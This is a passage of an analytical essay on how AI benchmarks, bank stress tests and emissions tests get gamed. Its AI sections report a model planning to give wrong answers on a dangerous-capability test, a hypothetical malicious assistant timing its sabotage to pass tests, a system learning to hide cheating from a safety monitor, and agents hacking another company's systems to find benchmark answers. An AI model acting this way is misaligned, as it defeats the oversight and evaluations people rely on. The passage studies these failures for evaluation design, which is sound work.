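Wang and Heckel's main criticism of the supervised version is that its result depends on the training examples. Some tests have no official training set, and others have an unsuitable one. For instance, the examples provided for training on MMLU are largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. When Wang and Heckel prepared one small model with 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points. An evaluator's apparently technical choice of examples could therefore change a model's score considerably, and developers would have reason to lobby over it.

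Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to copy. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what the test expects.
2. The model answers the test questions many times without an answer key. The method treats its most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

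Accuracy varied by less than one point when they changed the single question in the first stage. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because swapping one question for another from the same test is a smaller change than swapping whole training sets. To check whether the models were merely adapting to particular questions, they also trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

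When Wang and Heckel tested the models directly, the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed strongly. They became much more consistent after this preparation. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant agreed both before and after.

The method also changed how much extra training in reasoning appeared to help. In developers' published scores, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel prepared all of them in the same way, the gap almost disappeared. Part of that change may come from differences in testing conditions, which can vary between research groups, because the published scores came from several groups and the new ones from one. Models trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so equal preparation does not remove all differences between models.

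### Equal preparation as a safety metric

Equal preparation measures what a model can do after further training, which can hide how it behaves as released. Suppose one chatbot refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and another refuses 50 per cent. If an evaluator trains both to refuse such requests, both may reach 98 per cent. These scores would correctly show that both are easy to make safer, but people using the second chatbot as released would still get answers to half of their dangerous requests.

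The version without an answer key could do worse, because it reinforces whatever a model already does most often. If a chatbot complied with a dangerous request 60 per cent of the time, the procedure would treat compliance as correct and push the rate towards 100 per cent. The most common answer in mathematics is often right, but a regulator has no reason to assume that a model's most common behaviour is safe.

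To learn how a model behaves in deployment, evaluators have to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so the British AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected examples of models in deployment to check whether models were more suspicious during tests. Suspicion caused by the task itself is less of a problem if the same task occurs in deployment, because the model would be suspicious there too. Extra training on the format of a test would make the tested model less like the deployed one.

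Equal preparation suits tests of dangerous capabilities much better, because a direct test can greatly underestimate what a model can do. Wang and Heckel tested models on clinical cases that required diagnosing a patient from the medical history, examination and test results. Base models scored poorly before the two-stage preparation, but afterwards their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. A direct test of knowledge useful for making a weapon could miss a model's ability in the same way. The risk is greatest for models that anyone can download and retrain, since users can then obtain the capability that the prepared score measures. A developer could honestly lower that score by making its model harder to retrain for harmful purposes.

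The evaluator must be able to train the model, which requires much more access than sending it questions. Wang and Heckel used models that anyone can download. For a closed model, the developer would have to provide a copy, offer a training service or let auditors work inside the company. Each arrangement carries some risk of theft, and a developer that controls the training service could limit what the training achieves. The evaluator would also have to prepare each model separately for every test. Most of the models in the reasoning experiments were small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the results do not show how much preparation would remove a frontier developer's head start.

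## Observation: AI benchmarks and leaderboards after publication

Public AI tests show what developers do when the rules are known and a high score brings large rewards, including customers, investors and press coverage. Most of these tests measure ability rather than safety, and no licence depends on them. Their scores can mislead in three ways: test questions can end up in training data, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

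### Test questions in training data

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024, the best models scored over 95 per cent on it. The scores alone could not show whether the models had learned arithmetic or memorised the answers. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a matching test, GSM1k, that no model could have seen (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

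Human writers looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from AI. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and further checks. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones, so harder problems are unlikely to explain a model's lower score on the new test.

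The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test at almost every size, and so did many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models at the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Each test has about 1,200 problems, so a model that can solve 70 per cent of such problems will show a gap of more than 3.7 points by chance one time in 20. A small drop in one model could therefore be chance, and a consistent drop across a family is stronger evidence.

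Memorisation explains only part of the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8k's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model had a large drop even though it gave the wording a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second model passed on information about the right reasoning. Developers can also overfit by training on the test task or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test, and deleting copies of the test questions from the training data would not prevent either.

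Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did well either because their developers kept test questions out of the training data or because the models had learned enough arithmetic that seeing the questions made no difference. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. If they are right, GSM8k remained informative about the strongest models even though its questions were public. It was also of some use for the others. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points on the new test but still solved over half of the problems.

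A test can also stop separating models without any gaming, because faulty questions can hide real differences near the top of the scale. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes a version of GSM8k from which other researchers had removed errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

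### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day and vote on the models' answers, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of the model's opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of votes against its rival, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52 per cent.

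In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta had not released to the public reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

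Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". A Meta vice-president said a separate accusation, that the company had trained on test sets, was "simply not true" (quoted in *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026)). Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

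*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often developers tested models privately on Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In data from January to March 2025, they traced 10 private models to Google and 27 to Meta, or 43 for Meta if Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks is included. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on Arena.

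Private testing can inflate a score even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two copies of one model without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh, Nan and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of 50 identical submissions in which the differences were negligible. It objects that the original study's result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary.

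That objection explains most of the disagreement. The margins of error for the two identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. Scores for versions that really differ will vary more. The table shows how far the best score should exceed the average, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Versions tested | Identical copies (standard deviation 10) | Different versions (standard deviation 30) |
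|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 25 |
| 10 | 15 | 46 |
| 27 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 22 | 67 |

Collecting more votes per model reduces the gain from luck but not the gain from real differences, which LMArena defends. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company called private testing a legitimate way to find the version that users like best. This is a fair defence if the developer releases the version it tested and the public cares about the quality that voters reward. It does not justify the part of the score due to luck, or a score earned by a model that the public cannot use.

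Developers can also train their models on the site's data. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions whose results closely track Arena scores. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Equal preparation is meant to counter this kind of training on the test task. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

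LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the study put open-source models at 8.8 per cent when open models make up 40.9 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the study counts fully open-source models separately from those that developers release for download without the underlying data and code. Its estimates for the two groups, 8.9 and 29.7 per cent of the data, add up to 38.6 per cent. Google DeepMind also disputed some of the study's numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

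LMArena's practice differed from its published policy, which may be the most damaging finding for a public metric. The site had committed to showing models at consistent rates, but on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3 per cent. If only some developers know about private testing, gaming is also much easier for them than for others, which in the theory does more harm than gaming that is equally easy for everyone. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Based on the figures in the table, testing three versions instead of 27 would cut the benefit by more than half.

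### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

These cases show that gaming happens, but not how common it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for gaming across the industry and found no statistically significant evidence of it. Three of the five researchers work at the research group Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks using the formula

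score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

To look for gaming, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten that none of the eight had reported, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. If developers were training for the benchmarks they reported, or reporting only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the first group. The models did, but only by 0.12 units, or about 11 weeks of progress. When the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two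 groups at random, they found a gap at least as large 22 per cent of the time on average, and between 10 and 37 per cent depending on which benchmark set the scale.

The test could have detected a large advantage on reported benchmarks. A rough calculation from the average of 22 per cent suggests that a gap of 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, would have been statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over models also dilutes the effect of gaming by a single company. If one of eight developers with equal numbers of models had inflated its results by 0.5 units, the average would have risen by only about 0.06.

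The formula also doesn't detect inflation that all models share. If every model gains the same advantage on a benchmark, the formula lowers its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. Shared inflation has little effect on a ranking, but it is a serious problem for a pass mark because unsafe developers could all exceed it.

The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks makes the comparison even less clear. They counted a benchmark as optimised for by all developers if just one reported a score on it, and a developer may train for a benchmark without ever reporting a score. They also left out systems built for one benchmark, because these would have distorted their estimates of general capability. At least two of the nine reported benchmarks had some protection against memorisation, because LiveBench regularly replaces its questions and most of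 FrontierMath's were private.

The null result is compatible with the earlier findings. This comparison excluded GSM8k because it dates from 2021, and Chatbot Arena was not among the 38 benchmarks. The analysis is still evidence against the broad claim that AI benchmark scores have lost their meaning. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability score for each model explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation in results, which would be unlikely if most scores reflected preparation for particular tests.

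### Systems that recognise a test

Even with fresh questions and honest reporting, a benchmark can still mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes an early example. Claude 3.7 read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment, and at first planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Because it did so partly because it recognised the test, its correct answers are weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

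A system can respond this way without human-like intentions. In one experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tried to eliminate fast copiers by checking the programs' speed at certain times. The programs evolved to copy slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. Publishing a test gives an AI model more to recognise, because the test's questions, its format and articles about it can all enter the training data.

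Kovařík and colleagues use a hypothetical safety case to show how much this matters. A company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its coding assistant is malicious, and will release it only if it passes all of 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant would sabotage 1 per cent of tasks at random, passing every test reduces the chance that it is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can always recognise a test, it will always pass, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. Even partial recognition makes a perfect result weaker evidence. If a malicious assistant would recognise half of the tests and behave well in those, the chance after a perfect result is 0.7 per cent. If it would recognise 90 per cent of them, the chance is 27 per cent.

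Even an assistant that cannot recognise a test could use the published number of tests to choose how often to sabotage tasks. Suppose a company runs about 1,000 tests and will use the assistant 10,000 times after release, and the assistant tries to sabotage as many of those tasks as possible. Its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing every test. If it passes, it will sabotage about 10 tasks in use. Doubling the number of tests would reduce this to about 5, so testing still limits the damage when the assistant cannot tell tests from real use.

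Training against a safety monitor can also teach a system to hide its misbehaviour. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models a system that earns a reward of 1 for completing a task but loses that reward if a monitor catches it cheating. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 40 per cent of concealed cheating, and that cheating and concealment each subtract 0.05 from the system's total, whether or not it is caught. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.5, so the system learns to conceal its cheating on tasks it cannot complete honestly. The share of such tasks that the monitor flags falls from 90 to 40 per cent, although the system cheats as often as before. Stopping the cheating would require a monitor that catches more than 90 per cent of it when concealed.

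A regulator that judged developers by the number of flagged incidents would count this as a great improvement. Hochberg suggests comparing the results with those of an independent monitor that the developer never uses in training. If that monitor caught 80 per cent of concealed cheating, its figure would fall only from 90 to 80 per cent, and the gap between the two monitors' figures would reveal the problem. The comparison works only if the auditor knows how accurate each monitor is.

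An AI system can also interfere with its own test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a benchmark broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers.

### Restricted and delayed disclosure of test questions

Keeping questions private protects a test only while developers cannot see them. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. Branford and Kraft criticise the arrangement because OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions, though they offer no evidence that it broke the promise. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, and held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked.

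The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark measures how well AI systems withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain answers a system would normally refuse to give. The organisers publish the scoring standard and aggregate results, but restrict the prompts to authorised auditors and trusted researchers to avoid giving criminals working attacks and developers something to train against (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Cruz and Aji (2026) instead propose keeping an examination sealed until developers have submitted their models, then publishing everything.

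| What outsiders can see | Jailbreak Benchmark | Sealed examination |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | Published | Published before the test |
| Exact questions | Authorised reviewers only | Published after the test |
| Grading software | Main stages and error rates published, detailed settings restricted | Published after the test |
| Results for each system | Overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Results for each task |

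Outsiders cannot recalculate the Jailbreak Benchmark's results, or check whether the prompts resemble real attacks or whether the grading software favours one system's style of refusal. The organisers publish results for each type of danger, such as weapons, only as averages across all eight systems, so outsiders also cannot see how each system performed on each danger. Maple and colleagues say these measurements are not yet accurate enough to publish separately. The benchmark has only 24 basic prompts for each type of danger. With 24 independent prompts, a measured failure rate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, even if the grading were perfect.

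Restricted access can make up for this only if independent reviewers use it. When the report appeared, one member organisation of MLCommons had reviewed the attack software as part of the outside checking. A regulator relying on such a benchmark would want a reviewer with no stake in the results to recalculate the scores and publish its findings.

The sealed examination would allow much more public checking, but only after the results were out. Until then, everyone would have to trust the organisers to choose fair questions and keep them secret. Cruz and Aji propose that the organisers publish a hash of the sealed questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Outsiders could later use it to confirm that the questions had not changed. They could not tell from the hash whether an organiser had leaked the questions to a favoured company or chosen topics that suited it.

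Freezing submissions would stop a developer from testing 27 versions on the examination and publishing the best score, though the developer could still use similar private tests to choose which version to enter. Closed models would remain harder to check, because the organisers cannot rule out that a developer running a model on its own computers secretly sends difficult questions to a different system. Cruz and Aji therefore want separate rankings for models that the organisers run themselves. They have not tried the scheme, and they acknowledge that a small set of questions might favour some models by chance.

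Publishing the questions also makes them unsuitable for later tests, and old sets would help developers prepare for new ones, as in the theory of random draws. As a compromise, GSM1k's creators withheld the problems but promised to release them by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent, when the test would no longer be of much use.

That compromise works better for arithmetic questions than for jailbreak prompts, because a prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon may remain dangerous for years. Cruz and Aji accept that organisers may need to delay or censor the release of such material. But a regulator could publish a hash of its restricted prompts before each test. The hash would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and auditors with access to the prompts could later confirm that every developer was tested on the ones chosen in advance.

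## Observation: bank stress tests and vehicle emissions tests with known rules

Bank stress tests and vehicle emissions tests can show how companies respond when a known test decides what the law allows them to do. Most AI benchmarks can't show this because they have no legal force. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses a yearly stress test to help set how much capital each large bank must have, and governments let a new car model onto the market only if it passes an emissions test. In September 2026 the Fed decided to make its test almost fully public, but regulators of diesel cars made their tests harder to predict after a scandal in 2015.

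### From simulated losses to required capital

A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors and other lenders do. In the stress test, the Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession, applies its own models to each bank's loans and investments, and projects the bank's losses and income for about two years. It tracks the bank's capital ratio, which is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more).

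Since 2020 the result has fed into a legal requirement called the stress capital buffer. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo from the Fed's staff to its Board, give the formula:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends

The dividends count as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer is never below 2.5 per cent. If a bank starts at 12 per cent, falls to 9 per cent in the simulated recession and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5 per cent gives a requirement of 8 per cent, plus a surcharge if the bank is one of the very largest.

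Suppose the bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, including $100 billion of loans on which it and the Fed both expect to lose 8 per cent in the recession. The bank reads the Fed's models and finds another kind of loan, with the same risk weight, on which the Fed projects a loss of 4 per cent but the bank's own analysts expect 12 per cent. If the bank replaces the $100 billion of loans with loans of this kind, its projected losses fall by $4 billion and its buffer by 0.4 percentage points, so it needs $4 billion less capital even though the losses it expects in a recession rise by $4 billion.

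The floor of 2.5 per cent limits this temptation. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the combined ratio of the 32 banks in the 2026 test fell from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent. A bank whose ratio fell by the same 1.6 points would be at the floor, and so would gain nothing by looking safer, unless its planned dividends exceeded 0.9 per cent.

### A lawsuit over secret models

Before the reform, banks knew the scenario but could not calculate their own results. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) reports that the Fed had to announce each year's scenarios by 15 February. From 2019, the Fed also described the general structure of its models and listed the most important variables, but it withheld the full equations and coefficients. In a 2017 proposal, it explained that banks could use such details to improve their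 results without reducing their risks, and that they might concentrate their investments in the same assets or copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own.

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more transparent, partly because of changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards (American Banker, *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later complained that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

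The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other groups set out the banks' legal case in a letter to the Fed. They argue that the test's models and scenarios have the force of law because the test imposes binding requirements. In their view, the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional right to due process therefore both require the Fed to disclose the models and scenarios and invite comment on them. They cite *FCC v. Fox*, the Supreme Court's decision on fair notice to broadcasters. A court has paused their lawsuit while the Fed carries out the reform.

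### What the Fed now publishes, and when

The Board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to propose the changes (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) and 6–1 again on 30 September 2026 to adopt them (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the final rules largely match the proposals. The table gives the timetable from the 2025 proposal, including a date for the model documentation from KPMG.

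| What the Fed publishes | When | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, variables and coefficients of every model, with assumptions, limitations and alternatives | Every year, by 15 May | On material changes, before the Fed uses them |
| Proposed recession scenario | About 15 October | At least 30 days |
| Final scenario | By 15 February | None |
| Each bank's results | By the end of June | None, but a bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer |

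Under the proposal, a model change is material if it would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points in either direction. The banking groups wanted the Fed to seek public comment on every change, however small.

The order of events matters as much as the content. Each test starts from a bank's balance sheet on a single date, which used to be 31 December. The scenario came out afterwards, so a bank could not rearrange its assets to suit it. Publishing the scenario in mid-October would give banks 11 weeks to do so before 31 December. The 2025 proposal moved the starting date to 30 September to make room for the comment period, which also puts the balance sheet before the scenario again. The banking groups preferred to keep 31 December, when many accounting figures become final, and to publish the scenario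 by 5 January with 15 days for comment. Under either calendar, as with a private draw, banks commit to their portfolios before they see the scenario. This protects the test only partly, because the Fed also publishes guides to how it sets the scenario's main variables.

Banks with large trading businesses will now face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that hedges against only one will gain little if the other is almost as damaging.

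From 2028, the Fed will base a bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results if the bank takes the test in consecutive years. The Fed chose that date so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. According to 鲍, the Fed expects the reform to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would have that effect if each year's result were independent of the last, because the average changes by only half the difference between the new result and the one it replaces.

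Averaging weakens the immediate reward for looking safe on one date, but does not remove it. A result that is one point too low cuts the buffer by half a point in each of two years. Averaging also delays half of the Fed's response when a bank becomes riskier.

### The argument inside the Fed

Aiken and colleagues, who are Fed staff, warn that publication could create a "model monoculture", in which banks rely on the Fed's models instead of their own, and that the comment process could delay improvements while risks build up in assets that the test treats leniently. But they also expect outside criticism to improve the models, banks to face fewer surprises, and investors to judge each bank's risks better. RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) quotes Bowman's view that regulated companies should be subject to clear and transparent rules.

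Governor Michael Barr voted against the reform. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimate the risk. He also expected window dressing (making a balance sheet look safer than usual for the test) and temporary hedges that a bank could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks bought the same leniently treated assets, one mistake in the models could weaken all those banks at once. He said the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital.

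Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. This figure measures how much more lenient the changes would make those models, not how much banks would gain by gaming them. According to the proposal, a change to the revenue model would offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which banks have an incentive to make too optimistic.

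He also predicted that the test would only get easier, because banks would object only to the parts that raise their requirements. The banking groups' letter partly supports this prediction. The groups ask the Fed to give more credit for hedges and guarantees and to stop counting some losses twice, which would tend to lower projected losses. They also ask for finer distinctions between types of loan, which could raise some banks' projected losses and lower others'. Barr himself had criticised the new models for dropping some of that detail.

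According to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026), the Fed largely rejected requests in the first round of comments for a milder scenario, including a smaller fall in commercial property prices. The Fed also corrected an error in its published documentation, the kind of benefit that supporters of disclosure had promised.

Public comment takes time, however. In February 2026 the Board froze existing buffers until 2027 so that it could revise its models first. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the comment process was already leaving banks with outdated requirements. A regulator that changes its rule slowly can sometimes do better than one that constantly refits it, but banks also have longer to exploit a mistake in the rule.

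The Fed's main answer to gaming is supervision. An official quoted by GARP (2026) said examiners would closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure banks held enough capital for their risks. This could catch a sudden move into one type of loan. But an examiner who demands more capital than the published formula requires brings back some of the discretion the banks went to court to limit.

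In a speech summarised by Orrick (2025), Barr proposed that the test should no longer set binding capital requirements, so that the Fed could change its models and scenarios freely. To compensate, he would raise minimum requirements for all banks, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Banks would then have much less reason to game the test, but risky and safe banks would also have more similar requirements.

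### When a regulator should hide its model

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) ask when a regulator is better off keeping its model secret. Publishing the model leads banks to game the test, but hiding it can make a bank so afraid of failing that it avoids investments that would benefit society.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. A bank can make a good investment, which earns 8 if it passes the test, or a bad one, which earns 4 if it passes but exposes others to losses. The regulator's model is equally likely to pass or fail either investment, and a failure costs the bank 6. If the model is secret, the good investment is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 on average and the bad one is worth −1, so the bank makes only the good one. If the model is public and the bank sees that an investment would pass, that investment is profitable whether it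 is good or bad.

| What the bank knows | Cost of failing | Expected gain from good investment | Expected gain from bad investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model, 50% chance of passing | 6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Secret model, 50% chance of passing | 10 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Secret model, 60% chance of passing | 10 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Secret model, 60% chance of passing | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Public model, certain to pass | Any | 8.0 | 4.0 |

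When failing the test costs a bank 10, secrecy deters even the good investment. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, as in the third row. But if failing costs a bank only 4, the easier test encourages it to make the bad investment. A regulator facing both banks cannot choose one secret standard that suits them equally well.

Leitner and Williams prove that making the test easier can solve the underinvestment problem, but some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are not too costly. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that full secrecy is the wrong choice when the regulator is sufficiently unsure about banks' characteristics. Neither result settles whether the Fed was right, because nobody has measured all the quantities the answer depends on.

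Secret safety tests could cause a similar problem in AI. A developer might make its chatbot refuse ordinary medical questions for fear that a test would count some of the answers as dangerous.

### What banks did before the reform

The Fed's stress test results were predictable despite its secrecy. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that projected losses were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. A bank could therefore forecast its result from the previous year's. Publishing the coefficients still gives it new information, because it could not use that forecast to work out which assets to swap.

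Banks also seem to have prepared for the date of the test. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that between 2009 and 2016, tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, then reversed the improvement. Similarly, air was cleaner on days when pollution monitors were running. The tested banks were larger than the others and differed in other ways, so the comparison between banks is only suggestive.

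European evidence supports Barr's worry about relying on banks' own estimates. In the European Union's stress tests, banks projected their losses with their own models, within rules set by the authorities. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most under the 2016 scenario.

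Nobody can yet observe the effects of the Fed's 2026 rule, because buffers are frozen until 2027 and averaging begins in 2028. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the 2020 reform. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the scenario changes every year and Barr had called the one proposed for 2026 relatively mild. The scenario had been public since October 2025, before the balance-sheet date, and a Fed official conceded that early release could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The official thought the freeze had reduced that risk.

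A better check would be whether banks buy more of the assets for which they estimate higher losses than the Fed does. The Fed could also run a second, unpublished model on the same portfolios and compare the results.

### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

The problem in the Volkswagen scandal was that the car could detect the test, not that the emissions limit was published. To approve a diesel car, regulators ran it on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds and measured its exhaust. A standard sequence makes results comparable but also makes the test unlike ordinary driving, since the wheels turn for a set time while the steering wheel hardly moves.

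Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It then switched on the full controls for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, but reduced those controls on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal use. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

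Independent researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit on the road, so compliance was possible in ordinary driving.

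Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulators then changed the laboratory test, repeatedly running one part of the standard sequence. Emissions rose as the test went on, even though the exhaust system was hot enough to work properly. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its models for the following year.

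Outright cheating explained only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. In 2016 Britain's Department for Transport tested popular diesel cars and found no software like Volkswagen's in other manufacturers' models. Yet the newest cars, built to the Euro 6 standard, emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. Manufacturers had designed their emissions controls to work best under test conditions.

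From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test in addition to the laboratory test. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with an analyser attached. At first the car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. This was later lowered to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. American regulators kept the laboratory sequence but told manufacturers that cars might also be tested in any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter.

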